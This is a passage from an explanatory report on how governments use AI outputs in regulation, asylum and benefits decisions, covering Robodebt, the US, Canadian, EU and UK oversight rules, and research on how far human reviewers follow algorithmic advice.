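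According to meeting notes, Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, said that getting a draft rule from Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days, ready for review by the White House office that examines federal regulations. This can now take months or years. "We want good enough," he said. At a December 2025 demonstration attended by more than 100 employees, a presenter reportedly claimed that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Staff remembered him calling much of the preamble to a rule "word salad". The preamble is where an agency explains its reasons for a rule, and US courts require that explanation to show reasoned decision-making.

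In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that resembled a notice of proposed rulemaking, but one staff member recalled that it seemed to lack the text of the regulation. Employees told ProPublica that writing rules takes knowledge of the subject, existing statutes and case law, and that mistakes could lead to lawsuits, injuries or deaths. One thought the presenter saw the staff's future job as proofreading the machine's work. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people were left to check drafts.

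The plan doesn't necessarily amount to direct entry. If a draft takes 20 minutes, people have nearly all of the 30 days to examine it, and the White House office and the public would still comment on the proposal. But an official who starts with a finished draft tends to check what is in it, and may never consider something it omits, such as an exemption for small operators. Bridget Dooling, an administrative law scholar at Ohio State University, told ProPublica that it makes sense to try these tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

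Little of this had official confirmation. A staff member said that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration rule, but the rule was unpublished, so outsiders could not examine it or compare the draft with what officials kept. The department did not respond to ProPublica, and four senior technology officials in the administration said they knew of no plan to use AI for rulemaking at other agencies. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) takes its account of the plan from ProPublica's report. That report is therefore good evidence of what the department's leaders wanted, but it provides little evidence of how much weight Gemini's drafts have had in actual rules. Officials also adopted an AI output when they used ChatGPT in terminating US humanities grants.

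### Summaries that take the place of the record

The influence of an AI summary is easy to miss because the summary doesn't recommend a decision. The UK Home Office has two generative AI tools that write new text for officials to read in asylum cases. Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) summarises applicants' interviews, and Asylum Policy Search (APS) finds and summarises information about conditions in their countries. ACS was due to go live in January 2026, and APS had been in use since at least November 2025.

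To decide whether someone is a refugee, an official has to consider all the material facts and judge whether the person has a well-founded fear of persecution. An applicant may mention only once, late in a long interview, that the police came back to the house after a relative's arrest. If an AI-generated summary of the interview leaves this out, an official who reads only the summary has no sign that anything is missing. This makes an omission harder to catch than an invented fact, which appears on the page where someone might question it.

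In the Home Office's pilot, 9% of ACS summaries were inaccurate, and 5% of APS users were not confident in that tool's accuracy. These figures come from *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a joint legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, a digital rights group. The APS figure measures users' confidence, and the tool may well have made errors they did not notice. The ACS figure looks more like a measured error rate, but the Home Office has not explained what it counted as inaccurate or how serious the errors were. At the same rate, 10,000 cases would produce about 900 inaccurate summaries, though it is impossible to say how many would lead to a wrong decision.

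The lawyers mainly question whether anyone would catch the errors. Officials cannot click from a statement in an ACS summary to the passage it came from. The lawyers found no clear guidance telling officials to consider all of the original material, and they were not satisfied that technical measures or audits would ensure that officials did so. Applicants cannot correct the summary because the Home Office does not show it to them. The lawyers understand that it does not tell applicants it uses AI, either. They also criticise the limited testing for bias.

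The time these tools save makes the problem harder to solve. The Home Office's April 2025 evaluation reported that ACS saved an average of 23 minutes per case. A summary can save some time by helping an official find their way around a transcript, but much of the saving is likely to disappear if officials read every transcript as carefully as before. Unless the Home Office shows where the 23 minutes come from, no one can tell whether officials use the summary to help them read the transcript or instead of reading it.

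The opinion concludes that an official who relies on the summaries instead of the source material risks making a decision that is irrational in the legal sense, because the process is flawed. It also concludes that the Home Office risks breaching its duty to make adequate enquiries if it fails to assess the tools' accuracy and their effect on decisions. Where an applicant faces torture or inhuman treatment, an assessment without proper safeguards would probably not be as rigorous as Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires. No court had ruled on these points. The lawyers wrote the opinion for a campaign group using public information, and a court that saw the Home Office's internal guidance might disagree.

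Other governments are also turning to AI to speed up asylum cases. In July 2026 the German cabinet backed a law that would let authorities use AI in asylum and visa procedures, according to Abendzeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026).

### Robodebt

The best-known failure of direct entry, where outputs shape decisions without being assessed first, is the Australian scheme known as Robodebt. It used automated calculations to claim money back from people who had received welfare benefits, and ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019. The calculations followed a simple rule and used no machine learning, so Robodebt was not AI in the modern sense.

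The system first compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings that a person had reported to the benefits agency. If the two didn't match, the agency wrote to ask the person to confirm or correct the figures, sometimes for work done years earlier. If they didn't reply, or couldn't find their payslips, the system divided the income from each job by the number of fortnights in the period of employment. It then assumed they had earned this average every fortnight, recalculated their benefits and treated the difference as a debt.

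However, entitlement depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays 600 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100 dollars. A casual worker is listed as a café employee all year but works only in the first 13 fortnights, earning 2,000 dollars in each. They claim the benefit for the other 13 fortnights and correctly report no earnings. Their annual income of 26,000 dollars averages 1,000 dollars a fortnight.

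| | Using actual earnings | Using averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings in each fortnight on benefits | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due in each fortnight | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $1,950 |
| Benefit paid | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,850 |

The worker has followed every rule and now owes 5,850 dollars. The annual income was correct to the dollar, so checking the data would not have revealed the mistake. Most people claim benefits when they are earning little, so averaging tended to move income from the fortnights when they worked to the fortnights when they claimed. As a result, the errors didn't cancel out across many people, and the estimates were biased in the sense used in the weighting formulas.

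The scheme grew so large because people no longer looked into mismatches. Officials had previously carried out about 20,000 reviews a year, and the automated system could start that many in a week. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about 1.76 billion Australian dollars, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected about 751 million dollars of this. In 2025, it agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars in compensation.

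A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its head, the former judge Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The commission heard evidence from mothers of young men who had died by suicide after receiving debt claims. It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging in this way, but the proposal that went to the cabinet did not disclose the problem. Members of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals later rejected such debts in individual cases. The department did not change the system, nor did it appeal, which could have produced a public ruling. The commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the scheme in 2017. In November 2019, the government conceded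 in a test case that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

The commission's findings about law and administration also apply to AI. The agency made people disprove debts it had not proved, and an AI system that flags overpayments could be used in the same way. One mistake affected everyone the rule applied to, and a flaw in a national AI model could do the same. Appeals corrected individual cases but not the source of the error.

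Claims about opaque or unpredictable models don't apply to Robodebt, since anyone could understand averaging. It lasted for years even though its flaw can be explained in one sentence, so a system with logic open to inspection can still do great harm if those in charge don't act on what others find. A similar flaw in a machine-learning model would probably be harder to find, and lawyers might have no simple rule to cite. Robodebt also shows a limit of Germany's exclusion of discretion. How much someone earned in a given fortnight is a question of fact, and the automated calculation got it wrong on a huge scale.

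The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. Under the framework, agencies would publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. More than three years passed before the Australian health department published some of the rules behind its home care algorithm.

### The case for direct entry

Checking every output takes time, and long waits harm people such as asylum seekers even when the final decision is correct. The Open Rights Group's lawyers accept that speed and lower costs are good aims, and that the UK has a substantial backlog of asylum cases. The Austrian government argues that automating simple, similar cases gives staff more time for complex ones, according to APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026). That would improve the decisions that most need human judgement, provided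 the government doesn't cut staff instead.

Automation can also get benefits to people who would otherwise receive nothing. Austria already pays some family benefits without an application when the authorities have the information they need. Its new law creates a general framework for such "no-stop" procedures, which could help people who don't know what they can claim or who struggle with forms. An overpayment still costs public money, but it is less urgent for the recipient than a wrongful debt, at least until the authority asks for the money back.

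The Bavarian government's other argument is consistency. According to Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?*, the government expects AI to make some decisions "more efficiently, faster and more consistently". Two market traders with identical applications should get the same answer whichever official is on duty. Herrmann adds that people also make mistakes and that courts overturn some of their decisions.

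Whether to check each case depends on what the check would achieve. Suppose that a share $p$ of outputs is wrong, that a human check catches a share $d$ of the errors, that each uncorrected error does harm worth $L$, and that a check costs $c$ in staff time and delay. Checking every case is worthwhile if

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

In one fictional example, 1% of sewer charge notices are wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each error does 50 euros of harm. A check prevents 40 cents of harm on average, so it makes little sense if it costs 10 euros. In another, 5% of the outputs behind disability benefit refusals are wrong, a check catches half of the errors, and each error does 4,000 euros of harm. A check then prevents 100 euros of harm on average and is worth its cost. Nobody can put an exact monetary value on sending a refugee back to danger, but the harm is so large that almost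 any check that works would be worth its cost.

When checking every case is too expensive, an authority may still be able to check a sample. If one flaw makes 10% of its notices wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance ($0.9^{50}$) of containing no wrong notices. A few hours of work would probably expose the flaw, but only if the person checking works out the right answer from the law and the facts. An employee who checked 50 Robodebt notices by repeating the averaging calculation would have found no errors.

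## What must happen before officials may rely on AI analysis?

A public body that is short of staff may skip a check even when the harm it would prevent outweighs the effort. Several governments therefore require officials to test an AI system, or to keep a person involved, before they rely on its output. These rules are meant to have the output assessed before it enters a decision. The American, Canadian, European and British rules cover different systems and require different checks, but they contain very little on how much weight officials may give the output afterwards.

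### When the American rules apply

The main US federal rule is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memorandum's safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies or to AI inside national security systems.

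Elsewhere they apply only to "high-impact" uses. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as someone's civil rights, health, job prospects or access to public services. The rule so depends on both the weight given to the output and what is at stake. Agencies must presume that a use is high-impact if it falls into any of 15 categories, which include deciding who gets benefits, assessing the risk posed by visa and asylum applicants, and hiring federal staff. An official can rebut the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why the use doesn't meet the definition.

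An agency therefore has to know how much weight a system has before it decides whether to test it. An acceptance rate can't show that, as the Home Office's IPIC tool illustrates, so an agency may well fall back on formal weight and treat a tool as advisory because its manual calls it advisory. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies placed 110 uses in a category presumed to be high-impact but decided that they were not. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that many agencies justified this by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

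Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told the same outlet that it is much easier to determine whether an AI system plays any part in a decision. A rule based on that question would be harder to evade, but it would also cover many systems that hardly affect anyone, and testing those would take staff away from testing the dangerous ones.

The memorandum's wording is "a principal basis", which allows for more than one. If an agency refuses a permit because of a risk score and a site inspection, both could be principal bases, but an agency that reads "a" as "the" might exempt the score. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found 32 uses that agencies flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024 but not in 2025, including machine-learning tools that triage threats at FBI field offices. For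 more than half, the agency's reason was that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision. Still, 85% of the flagged uses that Brookings could match between the two years remained in the stricter category.

In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the federal workforce, advised agencies on how to apply the test to hiring. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result. OPM reasons that the official's own review then justifies the decision. It adds that human oversight alone does not exempt a use of AI.

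On this basis, OPM concludes that AI used to evaluate applicants is usually not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). Adam Starr, OPM's chief information officer, wrote that agencies had too often assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected to OPM's conclusion. A tool that summarises candidates and recommends some of them will probably have a large effect on who gets the job.

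OPM's argument holds if the review is independent, but the exemption removes the requirements to test the tool and train the reviewer, both of which would help make the review independent. The argument also applies only to the files that someone reads. Suppose a tool ranks 400 applicants and an official studies the top 20. The official can justify choosing one of those 20 over the other 19, but the remaining 380 lost because of a ranking that nobody examined. By OPM's reasoning, that ranking was a principal basis for rejecting them.

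### What a high-impact use requires

The memorandum sets seven minimum practices. Before deployment, the agency has to test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world results. If the supplier keeps the model secret, the agency can run test cases through the system and observe the outputs. The agency also has to write an impact assessment, which compares the system's expected benefits with the existing process and covers data quality, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the remaining risk.

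The other practices continue while the system is in use. The agency monitors the system's performance, trains its operators and makes sure they can oversee it suitably. People affected by a decision should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate", and the agency has to let users and the public give feedback.

An agency that did all this well would learn much of what it needs to decide how much weight to give the AI's analysis. But the memorandum sets no minimum accuracy, and it doesn't require the agency to measure its officials' own error rate or how often they make the same mistakes as the AI. An agency could find that a tool is wrong in 15% of cases, record this in the assessment, and deploy the tool once an official has signed. The agency must have a plan to stop using a system that is not performing "at an appropriate level", but the agency itself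 decides what level is appropriate.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that the practice would increase risks overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this power, has to certify each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency also publishes a summary. These requirements constrain the officer, but the officer's job also includes championing AI within the agency, which is a reason to grant waivers.

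Pilot projects are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer approves them, although the memorandum sets no maximum length. The memorandum also excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so a US agency could introduce an averaging calculation like Robodebt's without carrying out any of the seven practices.

In Statement 20, adopted in 2020, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, warned of what amounts to automation bias. Agencies might tolerate this risk in some settings but not in others, and the nonbinding statement leaves them to decide which.

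### What agencies have done

OMB's latest inventory, published in April 2026, lists 3,611 AI uses, of which 1,818 had reached pilot or deployment (Global Government Forum, *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government*, 2026). Brookings counts 445 high-impact uses, 12.3% of the total. In 2024, when the test was whether AI controlled or "significantly influenced" an outcome, the flagged share was 16.5%.

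The new test only partly explains this fall. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 because it began to include research projects, and only one of its uses is high-impact. Without NASA, the high-impact share would be about 14%. The Department of Health and Human Services is harder to explain. It reported the most active uses of any agency, 447 according to Government Executive (2026), but considered few of them high-impact, even though much of its work concerns people's health.

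Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the AI. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and took four others out of deployment or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. Neither of the State Department's two remaining high-impact uses had information about an appeal process.

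Agencies withdrew tools because of the deadline, but it is much less clear how many of the remaining tools were properly checked. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. A blank field doesn't prove that an agency skipped a check, and several agencies were updating their entries that month. But someone affected by one of these tools can't tell from the inventory whether a check was skipped or just not recorded, and the memorandum gives the public no rights they could use to find out.

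### Canada's four levels

Canada's rule emphasizes the stakes of a decision more than the AI's influence on it. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets management rules for the federal government, introduced the Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019. The directive applies to administrative decisions, which affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. It covers any technology that assists or replaces a human decision-maker's judgement, including systems with hand-written rules, so a department can't avoid it by describing a tool as advisory or simple.

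The department first completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire. Questions about the system, the data and the people affected give a raw impact score. Further questions about consultation and safeguards give a mitigation score. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the assessment takes 15% off the raw score. A score of up to 25% of the maximum is Level I, up to 50% is Level II, up to 75% is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. The table gives the main requirements as amended in 2023.

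| Level | Expected effects | Peer review | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief and reversible | None | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one outside or specialist expert | The system may decide alone |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one outside or specialist expert | A person is involved at defined points and makes the final decision |
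| IV | Very high; permanent | At least two experts | A person is involved at defined points and makes the final decision |

A department can also satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 55%, which would put it at Level III. A high mitigation score would move it down to Level II, where a person does not have to make the final decision. This is sensible if the safeguards make the system less dangerous. But the scores depend on the department's own answers, so a generous self-assessment can remove the main protection.

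Canada also publishes a register of the government's AI systems, which could let outsiders see how officials and systems share the work. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that the register describes technical capabilities but tends to leave out how officials use their discretion, what training they receive and how they deal with uncertain outputs. The study did not examine the systems themselves, so actual practice may be better than the register suggests. Still, a reader of the register would struggle to find out whether the person making a Level III decision does more than approve a recommendation.

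### The European Union's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those for public benefits and asylum applications. A system on the high-risk list is exempt if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Systems that profile people cannot use this exemption. The EU test also depends on how much weight the system's output carries, but its threshold looks lower than "a principal basis".

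Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies, interpret outputs correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. The Australian care tool, whose results assessors cannot change, would not meet this standard if the Act covered it.

Under Article 26, a public body that deploys a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents certain risks. Under Article 27, it must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers who will be affected, what harm they might suffer, how people will oversee the system and what the body will do if something goes wrong.

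The provider is responsible for most of the technical testing. Yorke, whose study of 37 UK and EU policy documents included the experiment with parliamentary questions, notes that providers must test against metrics and thresholds fixed in advance, but can choose them. For many high-risk systems, providers also assess their own compliance. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so the deployer can check whether it holds for its own cases. If a public body buys a model and turns it into its own classifier, the Act may treat that body as the provider, in which case no one outside the body has to test the classifier.

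These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. For high-risk AI embedded in regulated products, such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028. RiskTemplate (2026) reported these dates when EU lawmakers reached a political agreement in May 2026, and they have since become law. Until December 2027, a European benefits agency does not have to follow Articles 14, 26 and 27 of the AI Act, but it must still follow data protection law, including Article 22 of the GDPR.

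### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22. Under the new rule, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge this, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it used profiling to reach the decision.

If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, they have a right to receive information about it, make representations, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The Act lets organisations make such decisions more freely than before, but keeps tighter limits on the use of sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

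These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved from the start. A public body therefore has an incentive to claim that its officials' involvement is meaningful. The Act does not specify how much time, information or authority officials need, though ministers can make regulations on this. A caseworker who approves 60 recommendations an hour has a minute for each, which might be enough to confirm a parking permit but not to understand a disability claim.

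Other British requirements come mostly from guidance. The government's AI Playbook calls for meaningful human intervention in high-risk decisions, and a testing framework for the public sector recommends checking whether non-technical users can spot invented facts, bias and irrelevant answers. Testing this ability is better than assuming it, because the evidence on human oversight is mixed.

None of this helps if officials use AI without telling anyone. For *Fault Lines*, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services, focusing on support for children with special educational needs. Participants described council staff using ChatGPT "secretly" and pasting sensitive case notes into public AI models, contrary to national guidance. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that a council could test every system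 it has bought and still rely on AI outputs it doesn't know about.

### What the rules leave open

The four approaches differ most in what brings a system under them.

| Rule | Which uses it covers | Checks before use | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum | Output is a principal basis for a significant decision | Testing and an impact assessment with internal review | Exercise oversight suited to the use |
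| Canadian directive | Technology assists or replaces judgement in an administrative decision | Impact assessment, with peer review from Level II | Make the final decision at Levels III and IV |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Listed high-risk use that materially influences a decision | Provider's tests and public body's rights assessment | Be able to override and stop the system |
| UK Act | Significant decision about a person, without meaningful human involvement | None under this rule, though guidance recommends testing | Intervene if the person asks |

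A Canadian official who makes the final decision at Level III may still accept every AI recommendation, and a European official may be able to override the AI but never do so. Both could comply with the rules while giving the AI's analysis presumptive or nearly binding weight. The rules give officials the power to disagree with the AI, but officials also need to know when to use it.

Yorke found that the UK and EU documents generally expect public bodies to test AI before use, monitor it and test it again when it changes, but do not set common measures or pass marks. This leaves each body to decide what counts as passing. The British testing framework gives one illustrative threshold, that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. The Home Office's asylum summaries, 9% of which were inaccurate, could comfortably pass that test. An 80% threshold might be fine for a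 tool that suggests headings for internal memos, but it would be dangerously low for one that summarises evidence of torture.

Sample size matters too. Suppose that only 75% of a system's outputs are acceptable and a body samples 50 of them. The system needs at least 41 acceptable outputs to exceed the 80% threshold, and it has about a 16% chance of reaching that number. A supplier that could repeat the test on fresh samples would probably pass within four attempts.

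Rules that send uncertain outputs to a person have a similar gap. In Yorke's default set-up, a confidence threshold of 0.99 flagged 36% of the AI's labels for review. Of the remaining labels, 83.6% matched those of human coders, compared with 69.6% of all labels. But even if reviewers had corrected every flagged label to match the coders' labels, about 10% of all labels would still have differed because the threshold did not flag them. Reviewers would presumably also fail to correct some of the flagged labels.

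The consequences of failing a check are often vague. The US memorandum is relatively strict about missing paperwork, since an agency must stop using a high-impact system that lacks the required practices, but a bad test result does not automatically end its use. EU deployers must suspend use when they see certain risks, and authorities can order a provider to withdraw a system. According to Yorke, British guidance seldom specifies what should happen after a failed check.

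### Consult

An AI system can also influence policy while falling outside nearly all of these rules. The British government's Consult tool, still under development according to the 2025 transparency record that Yorke cites, extracts themes from responses to public consultations and shows them to policymakers on dashboards. It proposes themes for each question and merges those that overlap. Officials can then edit the list before the tool assigns responses to the themes.

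The British and Canadian rules concern decisions that affect particular people, whereas a consultation informs a general policy. The EU's list of high-risk uses does not include consultation analysis. In the United States, sorting public comments is not among the 15 presumed categories, and an agency could easily argue that a summary of comments is not a principal basis for a regulation. The strongest checks on a tool like Consult are therefore likely to be the ones officials choose to make.

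Officials can check the themes before the tool assigns responses to them. The main danger, as with the asylum summaries, is omission, and officials could guard against it by reading a random sample of responses before they see the tool's suggestions. If 2% of respondents raise a problem, such as the effect of a new fee on rural pharmacies, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The sample would probably miss a problem that only three people mention, even if it were the most serious one.

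To check the labels a tool assigns to responses, officials label a sample themselves and compare their labels with the tool's. The rate of agreement is hard to interpret unless they also compare their labels with each other's. If two experienced officials agree on 75% of responses, a tool that agrees with one of them 75% of the time may be about as consistent with that official as a colleague would be. If the officials agree on 95%, the same tool appears much less consistent than a colleague.

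Some disagreement is unavoidable because a response can raise several issues. In one question from Yorke's experiment, an MP described a women's refuge in financial crisis and asked the prime minister to support women facing violence from their partners. The human coders and five of the eight AI set-ups put it under law and crime, while the other three set-ups put it under social welfare. Both labels fit part of the question. Letting a response count towards several themes reduces this problem, though someone still has to decide whether a passing mention counts.

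Yorke's experiment involved a task similar to Consult's and gives some idea of how stable such results are, though it did not test Consult itself. When she ran the same default set-up five times, 65 of the 1,200 questions received a different label at least once. On average, two runs disagreed on 2.8% of labels. Changing the set-up altered between 5.0% and 11.6% of the default labels. She made the repeated runs about five months later, so some of this larger difference may come from changes to the model.

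The same five topics were the most common under every set-up, but the top two, government operations and international affairs, switched order under three set-ups. They never switched in the repeated runs, so running the same prompt several times, as guidance from six national audit offices recommends, would not have revealed the switch.

A minister who wants to know what worries people could reasonably use results like these as background reading. But they would be weak support for spending money on the top concern rather than the second, because a different prompt might have reversed their order. A ranking of themes also shows only what respondents chose to mention, and people who respond to consultations are rarely typical of the public.

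Yorke proposes that public bodies keep a short assurance record for each consequential use of AI. The record would cover the intended use, the model version and set-up, which cases the body tested or excluded, how the labels and conclusions changed between set-ups, who is responsible, and what result would trigger further action. Her study did not test whether such records improve decisions. For a tool like Consult, a body could add a rule on how much weight to give its output. For example, officials might use the dashboard to find responses worth reading, but cite the order of the themes in support of a policy only if that order stays the same under several reasonable set-ups.

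## Do human reviewers give AI analysis the right weight?

The American, Canadian, European and British rules all rely at some point on a person who can reject an AI output. That person protects the public only by rejecting the incorrect ones. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output on a question the reviewer would have answered correctly without the AI. Under-reliance means rejecting a correct output, or giving it too little weight. Researchers have found both, sometimes in the same people. Reviewers seem to do better when they can check an output against a page in the file than when they have to judge a prediction about someone's future.

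### Green's critique of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

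Green's main criticism is that people often can't do what these policies ask. In the studies he reviews, people struggle to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones, so they reject good advice and follow bad advice. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct about three times as often as they were. The obvious remedies don't reliably help. Explanations can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and in one experiment people who could see how a model worked became worse at noticing its mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Green thinks the task is close to impossible, because agencies justify adopting an algorithm by saying it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its errors.

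Green also argues that oversight rules shift the blame for faulty tools. If a rule makes a front-line employee responsible for catching errors, the agency's leaders and the supplier can blame that employee when the tool they chose or built fails. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green would require agencies to show that oversight works, and to win public approval, before they adopt a tool.

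The first criticism rests on much more evidence than the second. Green gives examples of officials using human review as a defence, but he doesn't measure how often a review requirement leads an agency to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. OPM's guidance on hiring fits his argument, since an official's independent review can exempt a tool from testing. The first criticism has exceptions. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff overrode many of the mistakes made by a tool that scores reports of child neglect and abuse. All of this research predates ChatGPT.

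### Automation bias and stereotypes

An official can show automation bias by stopping a benefit because of a false fraud flag, or by missing a problem in a claim that the system didn't flag. Psychologists call the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which reviews this research as background to a study of AI software auditors.

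Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands to test for automation bias and for "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In the first, 605 participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with warning signs that it might be wrong. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 participants, produced the same result, but people followed advice more when it matched a stereotype about a group. This effect did not differ significantly between advice from an algorithm and advice from a person.

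The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither effect. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the scandal from other differences between civil servants and the earlier participants. The test for automation bias was also narrow. It compared reliance on an algorithm with reliance on human experts, so it would miss the bias if people relied too much on both.

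Selective adherence is easy to miss in an agency's statistics. Suppose officials accept 90% of fraud flags against one group of claimants and 60% against another, although the flags are equally accurate for both. The overall acceptance rate may look normal, but human review gives people in the first group much less protection against a false flag.

### Risk scores in American courts

The best field evidence comes from studies of judges who receive a score predicting whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. Most of the tools that produce these scores are simple statistical formulas, much older than today's AI. Judges often override them, and *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of this research, finds that the tools have had modest effects at most, with no sign that judges use them as a shortcut. This evidence suggests that under-reliance is the bigger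 risk in court, but the same may not be true for a caseworker who has a minute for each file.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied a sentencing tool that Virginia introduced in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but they found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The scores also influenced judges less over time. In a simulation in which judges always followed the tool, sentences were shorter and fewer people went to prison, but reoffending rose slightly.

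Some departures from the tool look like bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who deviated from its advice tended to give Black defendants longer sentences. But judges were also more lenient with young defendants, even though young people reoffend more. This leniency is a mistake if the only goal is to prevent reoffending. But a judge may also think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who committed the same crime, and the score doesn't measure blame. A judge who seems to rely too little on the tool may therefore be making a value choice that the law leaves to judges.

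Judges also differ in how well they override an algorithm's recommendations. Angelova and colleagues, whose work the same review describes, studied 62 judges and found that some outperformed the algorithm. All the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, but the better ones knew which parts of it mattered. They were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances, which the algorithm did not consider. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct.

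### The Dane County trial

None of these studies randomly assigned scores to judges or cases, but a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly decided whether the judge saw a risk tool's output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 hearings from the trial, at which a judge decided whether an arrested person had to deposit money with the court (cash bail) or could sign a promise to return (a signature bond). The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and nine factors about criminal history to score the risk of missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes. The county's own formula then turns the scores into a recommendation.

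The design directly measures how much weight reviewers actually give AI analysis, which an acceptance rate alone cannot do. The percentages below come from the trial's decision counts.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the tool recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
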